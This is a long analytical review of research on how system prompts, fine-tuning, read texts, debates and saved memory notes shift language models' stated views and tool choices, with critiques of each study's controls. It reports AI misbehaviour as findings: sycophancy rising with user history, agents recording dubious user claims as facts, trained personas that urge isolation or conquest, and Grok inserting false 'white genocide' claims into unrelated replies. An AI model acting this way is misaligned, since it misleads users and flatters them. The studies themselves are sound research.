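Beliefs about oneself are more often connected to other claims by psychology than by the logic and geography that connect claims about Estonia. Someone who believes they are incapable may give up early or dwell on past failures, but neither follows logically from the belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied connections of this kind in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a core belief about the self shapes how a person reacts, copes, remembers and explains events, so most of what they measured was associated claims.

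In one experiment, ten open-weight models were trained on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The models then took a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with one reply for every belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. On the parts of the questionnaire that the training had not covered, the share of choices matching the trained belief rose from an average of 16.7% by between 14.4 and 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

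Wu and colleagues also tried stating the belief in a prompt, using a one-sentence statement, a persona description, or that description with 8 to 32 of the training examples. The most effective of five prompts shifted answers on the same parts of the questionnaire by 6.7 to 21.4 points. In some models, this was nearly as much as training did, although the training figure was not similarly chosen as the best of several.

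The prompts changed behaviour too. The researchers chose four tasks on which training had an effect and repeated them with prompts in four models. In 14 of the 16 combinations, at least one prompt reproduced the effect. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, on tasks linked to competence.

The clearest effect linked to competence was on factual questions. On questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones. When that option was absent, the two versions got about equally many questions right. They therefore differed in their readiness to answer rather than in their knowledge, much like the change in response criterion in the experiments on cautious prompts. A persona that doubts its own ability could make a chatbot withhold facts that its developer never mentioned.

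It is less clear whether a prompt instills the belief itself. Wu and colleagues estimated how much more a model favoured replies that expressed the given belief, beyond a general preference for positive or negative ones. After training, the effect was 0.51 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78) when they controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text. With the persona description, the same kind of control reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.02 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.15), so the prompted models might simply have preferred replies that sounded like the description.

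That control could also be too strict, because a reply that follows from a description will often resemble it. And the description named some of the habits that the questionnaire measures, so part of the apparent spread was in habits the description had targeted directly. The one-sentence statement is a fairer test of spread than the full persona because it gives the model less to copy.

System prompts that asserted nothing about worth or ability also changed the models' answers. Before any training, Wu and colleagues gave the questionnaire with no system prompt, with a standard assistant prompt, and with one that cast the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. In six of the ten models, the most frequently chosen belief differed across these conditions. Training on emotionally neutral reactions also raised choices of "worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 points in the three models where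 they tried it. A test of a confident persona therefore needs a neutral persona as a control, because almost any persona might produce a shift that would otherwise be attributed to confidence.

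## Experiments on agents that read, research and debate

Most of the prompts discussed so far were short and written to influence the model. An agent's context also accumulates text that nobody meant as an instruction, such as a book it summarised, another model's arguments or its own notes. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Geng and colleagues asked a model a set of questions, gave it a task, and then asked the same questions again with the task still in its context.

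The experiments measured the model's positions through stated answers and tool choices. For stated answers, the model chose between two opposing statements or gave a number from 0 to 100. For tool choices, it did a small task in which the options represented opposing positions, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the choice reflected.

### Arguing about the claim itself

The largest changes occurred in debates. Two models from different companies discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer, all chosen because the models initially disagreed on them. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated answers, and 72.7% when the other model used facts and data to persuade it.

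The question asked afterwards is the one the models had just argued about, so these shifts are not spillover. A model given a good argument against its answer may have reason to change it. The questions were also chosen because the models disagreed on them, so some were probably close calls, where answers flip easily. Half the questions were about whether to help with a request. Geng and colleagues note that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused such requests, which made it more likely to convince its partner that they were harmful.

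### Fifty-one questions after a book

The other half of the study is closer to a test of spillover. Six models read texts by or about political figures and summarised the parts that captured their spirit. Seven texts were conservative, such as Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, and seven were progressive, such as the first volume of Marx's *Capital*, each cut off at 80,000 words. The models answered 51 questions about American politics, from gun control to banning TikTok, before and after each text. In a separate research condition, an agent searched the web for material about each text and summarised what it found.

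The table shows the percentage of answers and choices that changed.

| Model | Stated answers, reading | Stated answers, research | Tool choices, reading | Tool choices, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
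| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Every model's stated answers changed less after research. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, so the models read far less continuous argument.

Not all of these changes are spillover either. One of the progressive texts argues for taxing wealth, so a new answer on taxing the richest Americans is a change on a target claim. Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* dates from 1790 and takes no position on TikTok or the federal minimum wage, so a new answer on either after reading it would be spillover. After reading Burke, Grok changed 19.6% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 2.0%, or one answer out of 51. The published results give a percentage for each text but not for each question, so they don't show how many of the changes were on claims that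 the text had argued for.

### No rerun and no placebo

The study doesn't describe rerunning the baseline or using a placebo text, so its percentages include any answers that would have changed anyway. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's lead author, says that statistical tests show the shifts are not noise. But the tests of whether each model shifted compare the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so a model that changed a few answers at random on every run would pass. The summary also describes the reading as training, but the texts were only in the models' context.

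The research condition can serve as a rough substitute for a rerun. Its figures combine random flips with any effect of the research, so random flips alone are unlikely to produce much higher figures. On five of the 14 texts, none of GPT-5's stated answers changed after research. This suggests that its answers are very stable, so the 13.5% that changed after reading is hard to attribute to chance. The share of answers that changed was 16 percentage points higher after reading than after research for Grok, and 8 points higher for Claude. The differences for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek are only 1.4 and 2.1 points, which chance could easily produce with about 700 answers in each condition.

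The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. On the 0 to 100 scale, Geng and colleagues counted movement away from a model's original side as positive. Grok moved by an average of 10 to 56 points after reading the conservative texts. After the progressive texts, its average shift was within about 1 point of zero, although 14% to 28% of its choices between two statements flipped. Either most of those flips were on questions where Grok had only a slight preference, or it became more progressive on some questions and less so on others. All the models leaned progressive at the start, which left less room to move that way. Longer extracts from conservative texts also produced larger shifts, as one would expect if the effect were real, but this comparison included only texts that had already produced a shift.

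A proper placebo would be a book of the same length on an unrelated subject such as gardening. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, used controls of this kind with much shorter passages. Five open-weight models made choices about housing, energy and work after reading a Reddit opinion, a neutral passage on the same topic, a neutral passage on another topic, or nothing. Neutral text raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed this increase to the opinion in favour of remote work and understated the effect of the opinion against it.

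The test of factual claims is closer to a test for spillover. The models accepted or rejected nine false claims about wind energy after reading unrelated passages about everyday activities. Acceptance rose in all five models, by 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. The same passages raised acceptance of false claims by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones.

That difference suggests more than a general increase in readiness to agree, but the models already accepted about 89% of true claims, so that rate had little room to rise. Suppose, using invented figures, that acceptance of false claims rose from 30% to 44%. If only readiness to agree had changed, acceptance of true claims would have risen from 89% to about 94%. Zheng and colleagues report little average change in acceptance of true claims, so greater readiness to agree probably isn't the whole explanation.

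### Masking the relevant sentences

The political texts may have changed the answers only because they contained arguments about the questions. Geng and colleagues tried to test this by removing those arguments. For each question, they ranked every sentence in a text by its similarity to the question's topic, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences with a note that the content was redacted, and measured the shift again. They also tried giving the model only the closest sentences.

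This experiment used two models, three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten of the 51 questions. The figures are percentages of answers that changed.

| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative | Grok 4, progressive | DeepSeek-V3.1, conservative | DeepSeek-V3.1, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.0 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Text without the 10 closest sentences | 86.7 | 73.3 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
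| Text without the 200 closest sentences | 90.0 | 53.4 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Only the 10 closest sentences | 76.7 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Only the 200 closest sentences | 90.0 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Masking did not consistently reduce the shift. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the text's overall framing, not from specific information about the question. If they are right, this is a clear case of added text changing how a model judges, because the text would contain no premise from which the new answers follow.

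The experiment is too small to show this. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, from three texts and ten questions, so a single answer changes it by 3.3 points. DeepSeek's fall from 16.7% to 6.7% is a difference of three answers, and its rise from 10.0% to 27.8% is a difference of about five.

The conservative texts changed 90% of Grok's answers here, and a test in which nearly every answer changes can't easily show whether masking made the effect a little weaker. In the main experiment, no single text changed more than 51.0% of Grok's answers. The paper doesn't explain the gap or how the ten questions were chosen. They may have been chosen because Grok's answers to them were already known to change. Scruton's book changed 26 of Grok's 51 answers in the main experiment, so it would be easy to find ten questions where nearly all the answers changed. DeepSeek's figures for the full texts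 are close to its average in the main experiment, which fits the idea that the questions were chosen based on Grok's answers. But the setup could also have differed in some other way.

Grok's results also fit the framing explanation less well than the conclusion implies. Ten sentences alone changed 76.7% of its answers, and the 50 closest changed 90%, the same as the whole book. So the sentences about a topic were enough to produce most of the shift, even though the shift persisted when they were removed. Both results would be expected if a book makes its case many times. An 80,000-word text has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so removing 200 leaves about 95% of it.

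The remaining sentences may also contain premises. An embedding model could easily rank "Governments usually make things worse when they interfere" as less similar to "rent control" than a sentence that just mentions rents. But a language model that accepted this claim would have a reason to change its answers on rent control, the minimum wage and much else. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings capture similarity of meaning better than they capture relevance. To separate framing from general premises, researchers would have to mask the statements of principle as well, or write a text with a conservative tone that makes no argument.

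### Stated answers and tool choices

Stated answers and tool choices did not always change by similar amounts. In debates, Claude's tool choices changed more often than its stated answers, while GPT-5's stated answers changed more often than its tool choices. After reading, Gemini changed 13.0% of its stated answers and 25.6% of its tool choices. AIhub takes such gaps to mean that an agent can say its position has not changed and still act on a new one.

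Some of the gap may come from the measurements. Gemini's tool choices changed by 23% to 33% whichever text it read, and by 18% to 32% after research. Because the change hardly depends on the text, it looks a lot like noise, and a rerun might have produced most of it. The percentages for individual texts also imply only about 39 tool tasks, so the two measures did not cover the same questions.

An action can also be weak evidence of a position. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and turned away an applicant whose documents were missing. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but a supporter of looser controls might well have followed the same rule.

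Noise can't explain all of the changes, though. After reading Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*, Grok changed 27.5% of its stated answers and 70.3% of its tool choices. It changed only 10% to 23% of its tool choices after the progressive texts, so the conservative book clearly had an effect, and that effect showed much less in its stated answers. (Across all 14 texts, Grok changed an average of 32.5% of its tool choices, not the 23.3% in the main table, and the paper doesn't explain this difference either.) When one model spent ten rounds persuading another, most of the change in stated answers came early, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

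A prompt could therefore pass a question-based test and still change what an agent does. If the car company's chatbot can issue refunds or book test drives, the company should test those actions too, with a separate rerun to measure how much they vary when the prompt stays the same.

### Notes kept for later

Some agents write notes about their users and read them in later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a note contains a dubious claim. In one case, a user insisted that throwing things away is never right and praised a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent recorded this as a preference. When asked in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalogue every item under that method.

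In some tasks, the second chat was about a different domain from the claim. In these tasks, the judge rated answers as relying on the claim in 43.4% of runs where the agent had saved it and 17.8% of runs where it hadn't. The 17.8% serves as a control because the claim was nowhere in the context in those runs, so the judge was evidently counting some answers that would have looked the same without the claim.

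The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already inclined to accept. Comparing runs of the same task only partly addresses this. In a more direct test, Mao and colleagues told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. Across all tasks, this lowered reliance on them from about 36% to 30%, so the notes seem to cause part of the effect.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent wrote a note that made the claim sound more settled than the user had, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. If the note says "X" instead of "the user thinks X", a model that reads it later can take X as a premise. Its answer might then follow from the note, in which case the unwarranted step happened when the agent wrote the note. Newer models did better. Under one of the two agent frameworks, the average failure rate across all tasks was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for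 GPT-6 Sol.

Even accurate notes can affect unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as skimming novels, and then asked for professional tasks, such as merging a large product catalogue. The models switched 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, for example a quick check instead of a thorough one, compared with 5% to 12% when given neutral memories of similar length and detail. An automated process had refined the scenarios to maximize this effect, so these figures describe a worst case. Some of the effect came from shared words such as "quick". When the researchers swapped the memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

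Longer histories of ordinary use can change a model's moral judgements. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They then asked models about separate personal dilemmas and checked whether the replies said the person asking had done anything wrong. A user profile based on the conversations made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to side with the person asking, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Invented conversations that revealed nothing about the user also raised Gemini's rate by 9%, so not all of the increase came from knowing about the user.

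### A related belief and an unimportant one

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) looked at spillover in conversations between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy played a person with a profile taken from a survey, and the other tried to make a belief important to that person more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the model playing the person how important the belief was, how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would accept violence for it. They asked the same questions about a related belief and about one that the model had called unimportant, such as the belief that mountains are more inspiring than beaches.

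Ratings of the related belief rose along with those of the belief under discussion, while ratings of the unimportant one stayed fairly low and stable, as would happen if the effect spilled over to associated claims. But some of the related beliefs were close to restatements. One pair was "Personal experience is not the only knowledge source" and "Education and knowledge can be acquired through various mediums", and anyone who cares more about the first has good reason to care more about the second. Low ratings for the unimportant belief are also unsurprising, since it concerned mountains and beaches and the ratings covered willingness to fight a war over a belief. Seckin and colleagues ran neutral conversations as a control for the main belief, but they report the related belief only for conversations in which the second model was pushing, so some of the rise in its ratings might have happened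 in any long conversation about the subject.

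## Why a prompt reaches other claims

Some evidence supports each of three explanations of spillover. A model may have learned in training that two claims go together, it may treat the prompt as a clue about who is speaking, or it may represent the two claims in similar ways internally, so that changing one also changes the other. These explanations are compatible, since a model that guesses who is speaking must rely on associations it has learned and must store them somehow. But they lead to different predictions. Also, part of the evidence comes from changing a model's weights, which may not work like prompting.

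### Associations learned in training

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) tested whether models have learned which opinions people tend to hold together. It used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups, and ratings within a group tended to rise and fall together. The system message gave a model one respondent's demographic details and one of that person's opinions, and the model then rated other statements as that person.

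GPT-3.5's average error was 1.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3 when the prompt gave only demographic details. Adding an opinion from the same group as the test statements reduced the error to 1.34, while adding one from a different group reduced it only to 1.67. Three other models showed the same pattern.

The gain depended on the subject. GPT-3.5's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 for statements about topics such as ghosts, but the four models improved by only 0.02 to 0.13 points on partisan issues such as gun control. The effect was therefore weak for the kind of association that links opinions on electric cars with opinions on the minimum wage, although these models are now old. The models were also role-playing a particular person, so their task was to fill in that person's other opinions.

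Nobody knows exactly which training texts produced those associations, so Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created their own. They invented three characters, each with two traits, and had a language model write 1,000 documents for each character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They trained a model on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then gave the trained model a system prompt that named one trait, such as "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing", and asked questions that could bring out the other trait.

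The table shows how often the unnamed trait appeared. Each average covers three wordings of the prompt, with 100 replies to each.

| Character | Trait in the prompt | Unnamed trait | Average | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 56% | 45–73% |
| Quanquer | Is fascinated by quantum physics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 21–62% |
| Ducky | Explains things like a rubber duck | Urges users to give up human friends | 45% | 37–59% |

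The same prompts never brought out the unnamed trait in a model that had not trained on the documents. The trained model also did not show the trait without a prompt or further training. Hahm and colleagues chose which traits to pair, and the two models differed only in whether they had trained on the documents, so the documents must have caused the spillover.

Any strong preference might still bring out the second trait after this training. Hahm and colleagues checked this with further training instead of prompts. The model named the acacia as its favourite tree in 9% of replies after being trained to love eagles, and in 0% after being trained to love cats. Across all three characters, these near misses brought out the second trait in at most 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% for the trait in the documents. Prompts may well be just as selective, but showing this would require a prompt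 about cats.

Spillover could also follow logically from the documents. The brief for the owl documents included the rule that anyone whose favourite tree isn't the acacia has no particular favourite animal. Together with the claim that the model loves owls, this rule implies that its favourite tree is the acacia. The other two characters came with no such rule. Quanquer studies quantum physics in order to conquer humanity, but that doesn't imply that everyone who studies quantum physics wants to conquer humanity. The 47% and 45% are therefore better evidence than the 56% that spillover can come from a learned association without logical entailment.

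Associations can also form chains. One set of documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. No document described both the duck style and whisky, but training the model on the duck style alone led it to recommend whisky in 64% of replies. If prompts can set off such chains too, some claims that a tester lists as unrelated may be indirectly connected to the target claim.

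The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary prompts, because the traits were tastes, aims and manners rather than claims about the world, and the documents repeated each pairing with unnatural consistency. In real writing, support for electric cars is only loosely connected with support for higher wages, and many writers favour one but not the other.

### Guessing who is speaking

The documents about owls and acacias described a character, so the model may have identified the character from the first trait and then answered as that character would. The same could happen without an invented character, because language models first learn to continue text. To do this well, they have to pick up clues about the author, because an author's later sentences tend to fit the earlier ones.

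The electric-car prompt shows how this could produce spillover. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture of two types of speaker, campaigners and others, and that campaigners are more likely both to write that electric cars are better for the climate and to support a higher minimum wage.

| | Campaigner | Other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the sentence | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of writing the sentence | 7% | 2% |
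| Chance of endorsing a higher minimum wage | 90% | 40% |

At baseline, the model endorses a higher minimum wage with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$. By Bayes' rule, the sentence multiplies the odds of a campaigner by how much more likely a campaigner is to write it:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.07}{0.02} = \frac{7}{3}$$

The probability that the speaker is a campaigner is now 70%, so the probability of endorsing a higher minimum wage becomes $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. This is the rise from 60 to 75 runs in 100 in the earlier example. Endorsement of the claim about the Danube stays the same because both types of speaker accept it.

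Each step of the calculation is sound, but it only predicts what this speaker would say about wages, so the change is still spillover.

The speaker account can also be tested. If an earlier instruction establishes that the speaker is a trade unionist, the sentence about cars should add almost nothing, because there is little left to infer about the speaker, though a direct association between the two claims could still have an effect. If the prompt instead attributes the sentence to a speaker who opposes minimum wages, the effect on wages should reverse. If the model takes the sentence as something any car company would write to sell cars, it can infer little about the speaker's politics, and there should be little spillover.

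Some experiments are consistent with this account but also with others. *Framing the Narrative* reports that replacing one contested political term with another, without changing the substance of the question, moved models' answers towards the side that uses the term. Someone's choice of term is good evidence of their politics but gives little reason to agree with them. However, the term was part of the question, so the models may have been inferring the politics of the person asking and agreeing with that person. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) links shifts in political answers to the occupations and interests in a persona description, as well as to explicit political cues. In this case the model infers the views of the speaker rather than the person asking, but the prompt had told it to play that speaker.

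#### Belief updating

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether models update in roughly this Bayesian way. They filled the context with up to 128 examples of a persona answering questions, such as a narcissist saying which statements it would make, and measured how often the model answered a new question as that persona would. In their account, the odds $o$ in favour of the persona after $N$ examples are

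$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. With the invented values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the persona's answer is 12% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. A long run of examples can therefore seem to have little effect until the model's answers change quite suddenly.

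Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering to push the model's activations towards the persona. In their account, this adds a constant to the log odds. With this term included, their predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B.

The good fit supports the idea that evidence accumulates, but other processes could produce the same S-shaped curve. The test questions concerned the trait that the examples demonstrated, so the experiment didn't measure spillover. One sentence in a system prompt is also a different kind of evidence from dozens of examples. If the equation still applies, the sentence's effect should depend on the model's starting probability. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 raises a probability of 40% to 70%, but raises 2% only to about 7%.

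#### Persona directions

If a model infers a speaker, its activations should contain some trace of that speaker. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a trace in three models. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and asked the models 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations over the replies that fitted each role to get a vector for that role.

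Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between role vectors. The most important dimension was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's ordinary assistant persona was close to the reviewer and consultant roles. In the one model whose base version was available, the main dimensions were nearly the same before post-training, so the model had probably learned them from ordinary text.

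If a prompt moves a model along one of these broad dimensions, it could change many traits together, including some that the prompt doesn't cover. Steering experiments support this for the assistant dimension. Steering activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities, and steering further often made their writing mystical and theatrical.

But the prompts assigned the models a role to play, so these results don't show that a sentence about cars moves a model along any of these dimensions. Lu and colleagues also found that how-to questions, coding and other well-defined tasks kept models near their usual persona, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. A car company's chatbot mostly gets well-defined questions.

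### Similar internal representations

Two claims might also affect each other because a model represents them in similar ways, whoever seems to be speaking. The best evidence for this comes from knowledge editing. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, wanted to predict which other facts would change when someone edits one fact in a model's weights. Their measure, CLaRE, takes the model's activations for each fact at a single middle layer, at the last word of the fact's subject. It then compares the two lists of numbers, $h_i$ and $h_j$:

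$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Baser and colleagues used five methods to edit facts in three models, GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and measured how much the output changed for other facts. The output changed more for facts with higher similarity to the edited one. The rank correlation between similarity and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the model, the method and how they measured the change.

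These correlations may overstate how closely the measure tracks side effects. Baser and colleagues chose the 1,000 pairs of facts for each model to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than random pairs would. For Llama 3, a second analysis of what they describe as the same pairs gives lower correlations, 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88. They also describe the evidence as correlational, since they didn't change the similarity between two facts to see whether the side effects changed too.

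There is a simple reason to expect the correlation for weight edits. ROME, one of the five methods, adds a correction to a matrix of weights. Leaving out an adjustment for how common different activations are, the correction has the form $u k^\top$, where $k$ is the activation the edited fact produces at that point and $u$ is the change needed for the new answer. When another fact produces the activation $h$, the output changes by

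$$(u k^\top) h = u\,(k \cdot h)$$

so the more $h$ overlaps with $k$, the larger the side effect. A prompt leaves the weights alone, and this argument doesn't apply to it.

To extend CLaRE to prompts, a tester could measure how similar the model's activations for the target claim are to its activations for each off-target claim at baseline, then check whether this similarity predicts which endorsements change more under the prompt than under a placebo. Similarity would add to the association account only if it predicted these changes better than people's ratings of which opinions go together. It also doesn't predict the direction of a change. "The minimum wage should rise" and "The minimum wage should not rise" share a subject and may well have similar activations, but a model that comes to endorse one more should endorse the other less.

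#### Numbers and animals

The closest test with prompts used a different measure of similarity. It grew out of research on subliminal learning, in which a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. One proposed explanation is that certain numbers and animals are entangled in the model's output vocabulary.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that a system prompt of the form "you love [number]" can make a model 156 times as likely to name owls as its favourite animal, and about 500 times as likely to name eagles. For cats, the factor was only 1.5. These are the highest factors among the numbers tried for each animal, and a tiny probability multiplied by 156 can still be small. Even so, it is hard to see what loving the number 087 could imply about owls, or what sort of speaker it would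 suggest.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether similarity explains such effects, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. Each word or number in a model's output vocabulary has a fixed vector, and Velmurugan compared each number's vector with each animal's. This similarity correlated only weakly with the animal's probability under the number prompt, at 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 in the 70B version. CLaRE compares activations at a middle layer, so it might predict these effects better, but we can't assume that a high correlation for weight edits will hold for prompts.

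#### When a prompt changes the similarities

A prompt may also change how closely a model associates two concepts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the system prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or its conservative equivalent. They measured where 9,493 common words fell on scales built from the model's activations, such as liberal–conservative and good–bad. Without a system prompt, these two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal prompt (a correlation of 0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative prompt (0.79).

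The similarity between two scales helped to predict the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model's activations along one scale, such as soft–hard, and measured how its ratings of words changed on another, such as good–bad. Under the conservative prompt, the size of this side effect correlated at 0.74 with similarity measured under the same prompt, but at 0.57 with similarity measured under the liberal one. Under the liberal prompt, the correlations were 0.59 with similarity measured under the same prompt and 0.44 with similarity measured under the conservative one. Adding a prompt may therefore make a baseline map of similar claims partly out of date.

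Overlap between directions isn't the whole explanation. Hahm and colleagues found that steering the trained model towards owls also produced acacias in its replies. After they removed the part of the owl direction that it shared with the acacia direction, steering still produced acacias in up to 70% of replies. The 70% came from the best of many settings, with ten replies each, but overlap alone would have predicted almost no acacias.

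### What a truth probe can add

If a linear probe for truth starts to classify a false statement as true after a prompt, the model's view may have changed. But the probe may also have stopped working, because the prompt created a different context from the one the probe was trained in. Studies of implanted facts and historical roles have produced conflicting probe results.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can easily mislead. They trained one on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, using the model's activations as it processed each answer. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general facts dropped from 99% to 12%, as the instruction required, and the probe's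 readings also reversed. Since nothing in the exchange was evidence about the facts, the probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the situation called for, which is usually the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it had to rely on a signal that worked on both. They tested it on prewritten conversations, inserted into the context as if Gemma had taken part. In one, Gemma comes to describe itself as conscious. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly, counting "no" as the correct answer to questions such as whether it has conscious experiences.

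| Questions about | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The improved probe's readings for general facts stayed about the same, but its readings for each conversation's topic reversed. In an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. This pattern fits the speaker account well, because the position the model seemed to have taken mattered much more than the ideas in its context. Lampinen and colleagues also think that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs.

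The model's answers had already shown that its endorsement changed. The probe adds that its internal activations changed too, but two further results make the probe's readings hard to interpret. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its own earlier replies. The probe then separated true from false answers to general questions less clearly, although the model still got 94.8% of them right. In a separate test, the researchers steered the activations just before the answer. Steering in the same direction made the model more likely to say "yes" in an empty context but more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation.

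Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar split with political prompts. They trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements without a system prompt. Nearly all of these probes stayed accurate on such statements under both a liberal and a conservative prompt, but their readings for contested statements differed between the two. For actions that conservatives typically defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal prompt, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. Good accuracy on settled questions therefore doesn't show that a probe measures the same thing on disputed ones. These probes also read the activations just before the reply, so they could have picked up the answer the model was about to give, as probes can during step-by-step reasoning.

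To distinguish a changed view from a failed probe, researchers can train a second probe under the new prompt, again on uncontroversial statements, and apply both probes to the contested claims. Suppose the original probe scores the minimum wage claim closer to "true" after the car company's sentence. If the new probe gives the claim its baseline score, the prompt has probably changed how the model encodes truth, and the original reading was an artefact. If both probes show the same movement, the original probe is less likely to have failed, though both could be detecting what the current speaker would say.

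## Deployed chatbots and outside audits

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, which the companies behind most popular chatbots don't give to outsiders. Outsiders see only the replies, and often don't know when a company has changed the prompt. The best-documented cases of prompt changes affecting replies come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In 2025, xAI blamed changes to Grok's prompt for unwanted replies at least three times. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in February an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Episodes in May and July affected a wider range of replies.

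### South Africa in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions on other subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of a genocide. Czopek lists baseball, animals and taxes among the subjects. One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and the reply didn't mention baseball. When another asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to South Africa, according to SpaceDaily. The screenshots of these replies were probably genuine, since Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC got similar ones.

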